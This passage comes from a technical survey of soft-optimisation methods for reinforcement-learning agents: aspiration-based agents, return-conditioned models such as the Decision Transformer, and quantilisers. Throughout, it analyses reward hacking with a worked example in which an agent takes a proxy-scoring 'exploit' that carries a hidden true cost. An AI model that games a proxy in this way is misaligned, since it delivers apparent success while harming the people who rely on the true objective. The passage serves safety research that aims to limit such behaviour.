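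The target that λ sets also depends on the maximum score, which an exploit can inflate. A tolerance measured down from the best option has the same problem. In the ten-action example, λ = 0.4 gives a target of 1 + 0.4 × 19 = 8.6. The agent mixes honest actions 8 and 9, never takes the exploit, and earns a true reward of 8.6. If the exploit's score rises from 20 to 200, the same λ gives a target of 80.6. The agent then mixes action 9 with the exploit, takes the exploit 37% of the time, and earns a true reward of 1.9.

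A fixed λ also makes the agent randomise unnecessarily. Sometimes the simplest way to reach a target is to take the best action first and the worst one afterwards. An agent with λ = 0.5 instead chooses between them with equal probability both times, so its return is the same on average but varies more.

### Carrying a target through an episode

The team next let the designer choose the return itself and had the agent work out λ as it went along. The agent then needs a rule for updating its target after each action, and this rule must satisfy two conditions. *Consistency* means the current target equals the expected value of the next reward plus the discounted next target. *Feasibility* means every new target lies between the lowest and highest returns the agent can still get. If both conditions hold throughout, the expected return equals the original target.

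The obvious rule, called a *hard update*, subtracts each reward from the target. Suppose the agent wants a total of 10, and its first action gives a reward of either 15 or 1 with equal probability. If the reward is 1, the agent aims for the remaining 9 and gets them. If the reward is 15, its new target is −5, but it has no way to lose 5 points. Its average return is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5. To average 10, it would have to settle for a total of 5 when the first reward is 1.

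*Aspiration rescaling* makes allowances of this kind in advance. Before acting, the agent works out where its target lies between the lowest and highest returns that the action could lead to:

λ′ = (target − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

Once it sees the new state, it aims for the same fraction of the range that is available there.

In one of the project's examples, an AI butler shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so two times out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples and it takes public transport. The lowest expected number of apples is 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the highest is 2/3 × 6 = 4, so the target is a quarter of the way from lowest to highest. If the butler reaches the market in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, and it aims for the same point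 in that range, 3.75. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Over many trips it brings home an average of 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

With a hard update, the butler would arrive still wanting 2.5 apples, buy one pack because it cannot buy less, and average only 2 apples. Rescaling corrects this by having the butler buy extra when it arrives, to make up for the days when it comes home with nothing. For the same reason, a rescaling agent has to give up reward after good luck. This is harmless with apples, but it would be strange to want it from an agent whose score measured patients cured.

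### When the agent has to learn its own limits

The internship project tested these rules with neural networks that estimated the *Q*-values, on the repeated bandit, the boat race and the empty grid. Rewards were scaled so that the maximising policy would score 1, and the agents were given various target returns between 0 and 1.

The hard update worked better than rescaling, although only rescaling has a proof behind it. The team blended the two rules using a parameter ρ, where 0 is a pure hard update and 1 is pure rescaling, and tested each setting on ten target returns. The agent's returns came close to the targets only when ρ was small.

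An ordinary maximiser needs its *Q*-values only to rank the actions correctly. If every estimate is half its true size, the best action still ranks first. An agent with a target reward also needs the sizes of the estimates to be right. Suppose the true maximum is 1, the agent estimates it as 0.5, and the designer sets a target of 0.5. The agent will then maximise, because only its highest-rated action appears to reach the target.

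Something like this happened in the bandit, where the *Q*-values were too low early in training. The agents therefore began every episode with maximising actions, whatever the target, and overshot it. Later they learned to avoid reward towards the end of an episode, and the average return came down to the requested level. An agent using the hard update can recover from its mistakes this way because it subtracts the reward it actually received. Rescaling instead relies on three sets of estimates, for the lowest, intended and highest returns, which influence one another during training.

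An agent that underestimates how much reward it can earn tries too hard, much like an agent with an unreachable threshold. A new agent is likely to make this error, which is awkward for a safety method.

A later variant used the *Q*-values of two separately trained agents, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, as the ends of the range. The designer could then change the target without retraining either agent. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, the estimates were accurate enough for rescaling to match the hard update. The method still did badly in the empty grid. One untested explanation is that the low-λ agent learned to stay in a corner while the high-λ agent learned to head for the exit, so each had good estimates only for the places it visited.

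These experiments compared the requested return with the delivered one. Whether an agent earned that return honestly is a separate question.

### Guarantees for an agent with a map

The team then removed the need for learning by giving the agent an accurate model of its world, including the probability of every outcome of every action. The agent can work backwards from the end of the episode to find the lowest and highest expected total rewards from each state. For any target between the two, the team proved that an agent using rescaling gets exactly that total on average. The proof assumes that the model is correct and finite, and that the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including a clock in the description of each state ensures that the last condition holds.

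An exact average reward is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a much cruder method also achieves it. The agent could toss a coin at the start, weighted to give the right average, then maximise reward for the whole episode if it came up heads and minimise it if it came up tails. The team pointed out that an AI asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

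The paper's own algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes. For each action, it sets a target as close as possible to the agent's current target. It then picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average target equal the current one. If an action can deliver the current target exactly, the agent can take it without randomising.

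An agent can still be forced to maximise or minimise for the rest of an episode. This happens when it takes an action whose range doesn't include the current target, because the algorithm then uses the nearest end of the range. For example, a butler with a target of five apples that takes public transport has a range of 2 to 4, so it aims for 4 and will always buy two packs if it arrives. Designers can avoid some of this by defining the range with two moderate policies instead of the best and worst ones, but the agent can then reach fewer targets.

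An exact target rules out nearly every policy, since almost all of them miss it by a little. A target range, such as 19 to 23 apples, allows many more policies, and a similar proof shows that the expected total will fall within the range.

### Aspirations for several quantities at once

Most real tasks involve more than one quantity. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the designer specify an *aspiration set* for several measurements together. One of their examples is an order for ten pieces of fruit, either apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each. For *o* oranges, *a* apples and a total cost of *c* euros, the set contains every combination with *o* + *a* = 10 and *c* ≤ 10, where *o* and *a* are not negative. The designer does not have to decide how many oranges a euro is worth, because the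 agent does not combine the measurements into one score.

The set of acceptable results has to be *convex*, which means that any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. The results that the agent can achieve on average from a given state also form a convex set, the *feasibility set*. With one measurement, the feasibility set is the range from the lowest achievable average to the highest. With two, it is a polygon that may have many corners, and computing its exact shape for every state would take too long.

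Dima and colleagues therefore replace it with something simpler. For two measurements, the agent finds three reference policies whose average results form a triangle around an acceptable point. By mixing these policies, the agent can achieve any average result in the triangle. For *d* measurements it needs *d* + 1 policies, and the resulting shape is called a *reference simplex*. The same policies define a simplex for every later state and action.

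At each step the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely from all those available, and one more for each corner of the simplex.
2. For each candidate, it takes a copy of the aspiration set and shifts it until it fits inside that action's simplex, shrinking it if necessary.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates such that the mixture of these smaller sets lies inside the original aspiration set. Among the solutions, it uses the one that makes the freely chosen action most likely.
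4. It acts, observes the new state, and shifts and shrinks the set again to fit there.

The aspiration set never grows or leaves the region the agent can reach, so the average results fall inside the original set. As with the single target, this requires a known, finite model in which no state recurs, and the original set must contain at least one achievable point. The construction also assumes that no simplex is flat, which Dima and colleagues expect to hold when there are enough actions with varied consequences. They did not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in tests on random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

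The measurements can also be probabilities. A designer can require, for example, at least a 95% chance of completing the task and at most a 1% chance of a known danger occurring. The required chance of success should be clearly below 100%, or the agent will keep working to remove the last bit of doubt, like the agent with a capped utility that painted extra cars.

An aspiration can start as an ordinary threshold if its upper end is the highest achievable return. Dima and colleagues note that even then the agent may stop being a satisficer, because the shrinking can leave later aspirations with an upper end below the maximum. A system that maximises overall may also set aspirations for its subtasks, so finding aspirations at the lower levels of a system is little evidence of how the top level works. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* (2024) sketches such a hierarchy of decisions for complex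 tasks.

### Eight points, honestly or otherwise

In the ten-action example, suppose the designer asks for an expected proxy reward of 8. The agent can meet this aspiration exactly by always taking honest action 8, which earns a true reward of 8. It can also meet it exactly by taking action 1 with probability 12/19 and the exploit with probability 7/19, since (12 × 1 + 7 × 20)/19 = 8. The expected true reward of this second policy is (12 × 1 − 7 × 10)/19, or about −3.

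The aspiration does limit how often the agent can take the exploit. Every other action scores at least 1, so if the agent takes the exploit with probability *p*, its expected proxy reward is at least 20*p* + (1 − *p*). For a target *m*, *p* can therefore be at most (*m* − 1)/19. The table gives the best and worst policies for several targets.

| Aspiration | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
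|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% to 21% | 5 down to −1.3 |
| 8 | 0% to 37% | 8 down to −3.1 |
| 9 | 0% to 42% | 9 down to −3.6 |
| 10 | 9% to 47% | 7.3 down to −4.2 |
| 15 | 55% to 74% | −1.4 down to −7.1 |
| 20 | 100% | −10 |

If the designer asks for slightly too much, an aspiration does less harm than a threshold. A threshold of 10 made the exploit certain, but an agent with an aspiration of 10 can take action 9 with probability 10/11 and the exploit with probability 1/11, for an expected true reward of 7.3.

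An aspiration also limits the harm from exploits that score very high. If the exploit's score rises to 200, an agent that aspires to 8 can take it at most 3.5% of the time, because taking it more often would push the average score above 8. The worst possible true reward improves from −3.1 to 0.6. But an aspiration does not restrict an exploit with an ordinary score. If the exploit scored 8, the agent could take it every time and earn a true reward of −10.

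An aspiration is therefore the best calibrated of the settings discussed so far, as measured by expected proxy reward. A designer with a correct model who asks for 8 will get an expected proxy reward of 8 in any environment where that is achievable. However, the designer cannot determine the true reward from this number, and here it can lie anywhere between −3.1 and 8.

The chosen amount can also be too large. An AI that aspires to exactly a trillion paperclips is not a maximiser, but it would still leave little room for other people's plans. The team regards aspirations as one part of what safe AI may need, and thinks a system should also refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals.

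### Using the freedom that is left

Usually only one or a few policies maximise a given score, while a great many fulfil an aspiration. The project's main argument for safety is that the agent can choose a harmless policy from among these many. To do so, it needs a way to recognise harmless policies, preferably without a detailed account of human values.

The team's first attempts show how hard that is even in a toy problem. An agent has a week to collect 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. To discourage extreme behaviour, the team first penalised targets close to the limits of what was still possible. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then did nothing for the rest of the week. The team next penalised large daily changes. The agent did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and harvested the maximum of six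 on each of the last two. Both penalties produced the extreme actions they were meant to prevent, because they took only the next step into account.

Dima and colleagues propose criteria that take the rest of the episode into account. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. It is the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, of the most random course of events the agent could bring about from a given state. If the agent can choose among *k* actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different ending, the value is log *k*. An agent that prefers low values will tend to avoid positions in which it could cause chaos, which Dima and colleagues relate loosely to power-seeking. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned by observing people. It is small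 when the agent behaves much as the default policy would.

They advise against minimising any of these criteria, since each is one more imperfect proxy. Instead the agent should draw its candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−β × penalty),

where the penalty combines the chosen criteria. With β = 0 the agent ignores the penalty, and with a very large β it almost always takes the candidate with the lowest one. The design therefore has a second strength parameter, which sets how hard the agent pursues safety.

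In the ten-action example, disordering potential does nothing to help, because the episode ends after one action and every action leaves the agent equally powerless. Divergence from the base distribution works much better. If the agent follows the procedure of Dima and colleagues with a target of 8 and this criterion alone, the results are:

| β | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
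| 0 | 7.6% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8.0 |

The expected proxy reward is 8 in every row, so the difference in true reward comes from β. With β = 1, the agent draws its candidates in proportion to their base probabilities. It earns a true reward of 7.7, the same as the best threshold in the earlier table, but that threshold took the exploit 4.3% of the time. If the exploit's score rises to 200, the agent's chance of taking it at β = 1 falls below 0.1%. If the exploit becomes five times as common in the base distribution, that chance rises to 4.4%, so the agent's safety depends on how rarely the base distribution produces the exploit.

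Dima and colleagues also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The row for β = 0 tests that idea when one action in ten is harmful. Random choice keeps the exploit well below its worst case of 37%, but lowers true reward by more than two points. The suggestion works only if harmful options are rare among the ways to reach the target, which nobody can assume where there are many ways to cheat.

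β is also hard to calibrate because its effect depends on the units of the penalty. One of the team's proposals is to set β so that the safest action is always a fixed number of times as likely as the most dangerous one. This removes the dependence on units, but it makes β depend on the worst action available. Suppose three actions have penalties of 0, 1 and 100, and the designer wants the first to be about 150 times as likely as the last. Then β is 0.05, and the agent barely distinguishes between the first two. If the third action is no longer available, β becomes 5 and the agent strongly prefers the first action to the second.

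### From aspirations to human power

The project leader's more recent work takes a different approach. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that has no task of its own and tries to keep people able to achieve whatever they may want. They measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of *k* outcomes with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, and unreliable outcomes count for less. The robot adds up this power across people and time, giving extra weight to people who have little.

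This robot has an objective and prefers more of it, which the aspiration designs set out to avoid. It pursues the objective softly, with a strength parameter β*ᵣ*. In the version of Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the probability of an action is proportional to

2^(β*ᵣ* × *Qᵣ*),

where *Qᵣ* is the long-term human power that the robot expects after the action, in bits. With β*ᵣ* = 5, an action that adds one bit is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as one that adds nothing.

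Measuring the objective in bits gives β*ᵣ* a clearer meaning than most such parameters. If a delay reduces all the relevant values by the same factor, it subtracts the same number of bits from the objective for every action and leaves the actions' relative probabilities unchanged. The robot is therefore as careful not to disempower people in the distant future as it is not to disempower them tomorrow.

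The unit doesn't determine which value a designer should choose. Heitzig and Potham describe choosing β*ᵣ* as a trade-off between two risks. If it is too low, the robot will often take actions that reduce human power even by its own measure. If it is too high, the robot will favour actions that only appear to increase power, because its model is wrong or the measure leaves something out. They give no formula for balancing these risks, and estimating the second would require knowing how wrong the measure is.

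The 2025 paper includes one small test, in which a robot and a human share a gridworld. A locked door separates the human from a goal that the robot knows nothing about. During training, β*ᵣ* rose from 1 to a final value of 5. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a soft maximiser can be useful without knowing what a person wants. But because every run ended at the same value of β*ᵣ*, and the environment contained no flawed measure for the robot to exploit, the test doesn't show what β*ᵣ* controls. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

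Heitzig and Potham do mention a version closer to the older idea, in which human power would be a constraint on some other task. For instance, the robot might have to keep human power from falling below its starting level. They set this option aside, noting that the constraint could be impossible to satisfy.

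## Do agents trained to follow a requested return deliver it?

An agent with an aspiration has to estimate how much reward each action can lead to, and SatisfIA's learning agents missed their targets when those estimates were wrong. *Return-conditioned learning* is designed to avoid these estimates. A model is trained on recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. When the user requests a return, the model acts as the recorded agents did in episodes that ended with that return. The requested return is the strength parameter, and one trained model should cover every setting that the records contain.

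### Rewards as commands

Many reinforcement learning methods predict reward from actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the reverse, with an agent that takes a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs actions. The agent trains on its own past. Whatever it did between two moments is a correct example of how to earn the reward it earned in that time, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

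*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiments. It explains the method with a toy problem in which one opening move earns 2 points and leads to a move that loses 1, while the other earns 1 point and ends the episode. An agent asked for 1 point in one step chooses the move that ends the episode. An agent asked for 1 point in two steps chooses the other opening move, earning 2 points and then losing 1.

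In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, one trained agent's returns had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested. This is good evidence that higher requests lead to higher returns, but weaker evidence that the agent delivers the amount requested, since an agent that always delivered half the requested return would have a perfect correlation. Some agents also failed to produce very low returns on request. The training procedure kept only the best episodes so far, so the agents saw low returns only early in training.

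The best-known version is the *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021), which uses the type of neural network behind language models. It reads an episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, where the *return-to-go* is the reward still to come. The user sets the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives, as in SatisfIA's hard update. Chen and colleagues plotted requested against achieved returns for several Atari games and simulated robots. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly for Pong and two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the model could score more than the best recorded episode when asked to.

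### When luck decides the return

A perfect model with unlimited data would still miss some requests. By Bayes' rule, it takes an action with probability

P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation).

An agent trained to follow a requested return weights each action by how often the recorded agents took it, multiplied by how often the action led to that return. The other returns that the action might bring do not affect this weight.

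Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give an example with two actions in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The rewards here are larger than theirs to make the example easier to follow. A safe action always gives a reward of 9. A gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 1. The training data contain 100 episodes of each action.

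| Requested return | Matching episodes | What the model does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 losing gambles | always gambles | 1 |
| 9 | 100 safe actions | always plays safe | 9 |
| 10 | 10 winning gambles | always gambles | 1 |

Raising the requested return from 9 to 10 cuts the average return from 9 to 1, so a higher request does not even reliably produce a higher return. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

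Sometimes no request gives a good result. Suppose that action A succeeds 90% of the time but the recorded agents took it in only 10% of episodes, and that action B succeeds 10% of the time and they took it in the rest. Out of 100 episodes, each action accounts for nine successes. A model trained on these episodes and asked to succeed therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds half the time, although it could succeed 90% of the time by always choosing A.

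Trained networks make the same mistake. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a gambling task in which one of three actions always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. A third of the recorded episodes that returned exactly 1 were lucky gambles, so a model that imitated the recorded episodes perfectly would average −0.17 when asked for 1. Their Decision Transformer averaged at most −0.02, whatever return it was asked for. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, it did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

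These failures are consistent with a proof by Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, that imitating only the successful episodes never lowers the success rate, because the proof applies to whatever event the designer counts as success. In the two-action gamble, a model asked for a return of 10 gets it in 10% of episodes, up from 5% in the records, but its average return falls from 5 to 1. Russo treats a return threshold as a proxy for the true objective, and warns that using one can increase the measured improvement while moving the policy away from what the designer wants.

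Schmidhuber had already suggested conditioning on expected rewards in random environments, and Paster and colleagues developed a method for this called ESPER. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and its training penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict how the environment will respond. For example, the first network is penalised for grouping winning gambles together, because membership of that group predicts a win, but not for grouping all gambles together. ESPER then labels every episode with its group's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the labels.

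The return requested from an ESPER agent is therefore an average, like an aspiration. The agent earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling task, and in 2048 users could set it to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of games. But the method needs a decent model of how the environment responds, and its training is sensitive to the settings.

### What the records must contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the model comes close to the requested return under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, the records must include enough episodes with the requested return, and the request must fall by each reward received. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then with unlimited data

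requested return − expected return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) *H*²,

where ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of recorded episodes with the requested return, and *H* is the number of steps.

In a ten-step task with a maximum return of 10 and a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step, the agent's expected return falls short of the request by at most 1.2 points if a tenth of the recorded episodes had the requested return. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. The theorem limits only the shortfall, but a designer who wants restraint would care at least as much about an agent that earns more than requested.

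High returns can be extremely rare in the records even when the environment has no randomness. In another of their examples, an agent first chooses between a path that can give a reward of 1 per step and a path that can give 0.5, but the recorded agents seldom collected the larger reward. Episodes with a return of 3 therefore came from the worse path about 16 times as often as from the better one. To make the model prefer the better path in a 20-step episode, the user has to request a return of more than 10, which fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion would have. This is a serious defect in a method for finding the best policy, but it matters much less to a user who actually wants a return of 3, since the worse path can produce it.

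No episodes match a requested return outside the recorded range, so the result depends on how the network generalises. The network may extrapolate sensibly, as in Seaquest, but the theorem does not cover such requests.

### How close the match is now

Even for ordinary requests, later researchers found that the requested return often had little effect on the Decision Transformer's behaviour. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) traced this to the network's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. These weights sum to 1, and the states received most of the total, leaving little for the returns. A simulated four-legged robot kept earning reward at a nearly constant rate after reaching its target return, and greatly overshot every request.

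Their redesign makes the returns harder to ignore. It separates them from the states and actions, and adds a stage in which attention goes only to the returns. It also rescales and shifts the network's representation of each state and action by amounts computed from the return-to-go at that step.

Tanaka and colleagues took the range of returns in the records, left out the top and bottom 5%, and requested seven evenly spaced values. They rescaled returns so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest was 100, and measured error as the average absolute difference between the requested and achieved returns. Across twelve sets of robot data, the average error fell from 19.5 for the Decision Transformer to 10.8 for the new model. Across four Atari games it fell from 67 to 21, with much of the gain coming from one game, Qbert. In the robot data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5 on one set of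 records for the four-legged robot, but hardly changed on another set for HalfCheetah, from 36.9 to 36.3.

In the recent work discussed here, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest match between requested and delivered returns. Its model, Q-ALIGN DT, reintroduces the value estimates that return-conditioned learning had tried to avoid. Training changes the requested return slightly, compares the estimated values of the two resulting actions, and penalises the model if the higher request produces the action with the lower value. The penalty enforces only the direction of the change, because Yang and Zhang did not trust the size of the estimates. Calibration has to come from the rest of the training, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded actions from recorded returns.

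They tested several models on three simulated robots, with three datasets for each robot. The table shows the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Model | Average error | Lowest and highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 11.4 to 30.9 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.6 | 6.5 to 50.2 |
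| QT, which also favours actions with high estimated value | 34.2 | 21.2 to 63.7 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 1.2 to 17.8 |

An agent that ignores the request and always scores 50 would have an error of about 29 if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Decision Transformer's errors for HalfCheetah were 31, 29 and 20, so it did no better than this agent on two of the three sets of records. QT did worse than this agent on average because it pursues high scores whatever the request. Q-ALIGN DT is a large improvement, but its typical error of 9 points is still far from what an aspiration-based agent can guarantee with a correct model of its world, which is an average that matches the request exactly.

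The results also depend heavily on which returns the researchers request. On one set of HalfCheetah records, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 1.8 for their model, while Yang and Zhang measured 50.2 for the same design. The two error measures differ somewhat, but the gap most likely arose because Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns within the recorded range, while Yang and Zhang requested scores up to expert level, which the recorded agent had never reached. The choice of requested returns probably also explains why HalfCheetah looked so good in the original Decision Transformer plots.

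Researchers can also check the actions while the agent is running. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes several actions, each for a slightly different requested return. A second part of the model estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes the one whose estimate is closest to the original request. The error is small if the estimates are accurate and one of the proposed actions has about the right value. In a simulated medical task, changing the requested return shifted a single trained policy between cautious treatment and more aggressive treatment with a higher risk of side effects.

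Users who want the best possible score often request a return far above any in the records, and Yang and Zhang designed their model to handle such requests. They proved that, as the requested return grows, an idealised version of the model chooses the action with the highest estimated value. A designer who sets the request much too high will therefore get a maximiser.

### Moderate requests when the records contain hacks

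All these errors compare requested and achieved proxy reward, so a model could score perfectly while hacking in every episode. Suppose the records come from the base distribution in the ten-action example, so that 1% of them contain the exploit. A perfect model asked for 8 always takes honest action 8, since no other action ever returned 8. This is better than giving an agent an aspiration of 8, which it can also meet by mixing the exploit with honest action 1.

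The request stops working as a safeguard when the exploit has an ordinary score.

| Exploit in the records | Chance of the exploit at a request of 8 | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 20 or 200, in 1% of episodes | 0% | 8 |
| Scores 8, in 1% of episodes | 8.3% | 6.5 |
| Scores 8, in 5% of episodes | 32% | 2.2 |

Whether the agent hacks depends on the share of hacks among the recorded episodes with the requested return. In the boat race, records of people racing would contain few hacks at the average human score, but records from an agent's own training might contain many, from when it was still learning to circle the lagoon. Research in this area often uses training records. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used Atari data from another agent's training.

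The wording of the command matters too. Schmidhuber also described commands for *more than* a given reward, which set a threshold instead of a target. A perfect model asked for at least 7 would take the exploit 2.9% of the time, the same rate as the threshold agent that chose in proportion to base probability.

In longer episodes, an agent can use an exploit and still end with a moderate total. Suppose the agent plays the ten-action game three times, with the exploit scoring 20 again, and the user asks for a total of 24, an average of 8 per round. Most recorded episodes with that total are honest, but some combine one exploit with two low-scoring honest actions, such as 20 + 1 + 3. A model that matched the recorded data perfectly would therefore use the exploit in 7.6% of episodes when asked for 24.

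This gets worse when a fault wipes out the reward from the first round, because the program still requests 24 from the two remaining rounds. Honest actions can earn at most 18, so the only matching records combine the exploit with honest action 4, and the model takes the exploit every time.

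## What does a quantiliser guarantee, and how should its setting be chosen?

A model trained to follow a requested return hacks at the same rate as the matching episodes in its records, and its designer may not know that rate. A *quantiliser* limits this rate. It draws its action at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected proxy reward. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop.

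MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer. The AI could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common, and a badly specified utility function might score that plan highly. People rarely do such things, so a quantiliser with a human base distribution is less likely to do them than a maximiser.

### How the guarantee works

Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. The quantiliser starts with the highest-ranked action and works downwards, giving each action a probability of γ(*a*)/*q* until the total reaches 1. The last action it reaches gets whatever probability is left, and lower-ranked actions get none. With *q* = 1, the quantiliser samples from the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, although it can choose only actions with nonzero probability under the base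 distribution.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Suppose now that each action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), zero or more, which the proxy leaves out. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantiliser's probability for each action, then

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (expected cost under the base distribution)/*q*.

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. The designer needs to know only that the base distribution's average cost is low, not which actions are costly.

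Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same protection gets more expected proxy reward. The protection is that expected cost stays within 1/*q* times the base level, wherever the hidden costs lie. If a policy made any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and all the cost lay on that action, the policy would exceed this limit. A protected policy therefore can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/*q*. It gets the most proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as this cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until no probability is left, which is what a quantiliser does.

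The theorem applies to a single choice by an agent that has no information about which actions carry hidden costs. It also makes the important assumption that these costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but not underrate it.

### Turning *q* down

In the ten-action example, the base distribution takes the exploit 1% of the time and each honest action 11% of the time. At *q* = 0.5, the quantiliser can at most double these probabilities, to 2% and 22%. It takes the exploit with probability 2%, honest actions 6 to 9 with probability 22% each, and action 5 with the remaining 10%.

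| *q* | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.15 | 4.85 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.23 | 4.3% | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 20 | −10 |

The exploit has a hidden cost of 30, so the base distribution's average cost is 0.3. The gap between proxy and true reward is exactly 0.3/*q* in every row. This makes the example a worst case for the theorem, with the whole cost on the top-ranked action.

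Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe how a designer could use the bound to choose *q*. If the average error under the base distribution is at most *c*, and the designer will accept an average error of *r*, then *q* should be *c*/*r*. Here, accepting an error of 1.3 gives *q* = 0.23, and accepting 3 gives *q* = 0.1. They call this risky, because raising *r* will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure".

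The table shows how that can happen. Expected proxy reward rises steadily as *q* falls, so the dial passes the direction test, and someone watching only the proxy would see constant improvement. True reward also rises at first, because the agent is dropping poor honest actions. By *q* = 0.12, only action 9 and the exploit remain. Lowering *q* further can't improve the honest choice, but each halving still doubles the chance of the exploit. True reward in this range is 9 − 0.19/*q*, which falls slowly at first and then very fast.

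Testing may not give much warning. If the exploit came up once in a million choices from the base distribution, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.001 would take it once in a thousand, and a few hundred trials would probably not reveal it. At *q* = 0.000001, the quantiliser would take the exploit every time.

In this example, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.23 behaves like an agent that has a threshold of 8 and chooses among acceptable actions in proportion to their base probability. The two rules differ when circumstances change, because the threshold agent keeps the same minimum score while the quantiliser keeps sampling from the same top fraction of the base distribution. Suppose honest actions 7, 8 and 9 disappear and their probability is spread proportionally over the remaining actions. The threshold agent can then take only the exploit. The quantiliser mostly takes actions 5 and 6, takes the exploit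 6.5% of the time, and earns a true reward of 4.7.

Raising the exploit's score from 20 to 200 doesn't change the quantiliser's choices either, since the exploit was already at the top of the ranking. A quantiliser also limits exploits with ordinary scores, which an aspiration does not. Even if the exploit scored 8, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.23 would take it at most 4.3% of the time.

A quantiliser's weak point is its base distribution. If the exploit becomes five times as common in that distribution, the same quantiliser takes it 22% of the time and its true reward drops from 7.7 to 4.5, barely above the 4.2 it would earn by copying the new base distribution. The best setting rises from 0.23 to about 0.47.

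### Calculating *q* from the quality of the proxy

The choice of acceptable error *r* is subjective, and it would be better if the designer didn't have to make it. Gillen (2023) proposes deriving *q* from evidence about how good the proxy is, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. The agent could then optimise harder when its proxy is reliable, and would stay close to the base distribution when the proxy is poor.

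Taylor had worked out a simple version of this. If the proxy's average error under the base distribution is at most *k*, then

expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − *k*/*q*,

and the designer picks the *q* that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. In the ten-action example, the correct *k* is 0.3, and the formula selects *q* = 0.23, the best setting in the table. It does so without any information about which action is faulty. The trouble starts when *k* is wrong.

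| Assumed average error *k* | Chosen *q* | Guarantee the designer expects | Actual true reward |
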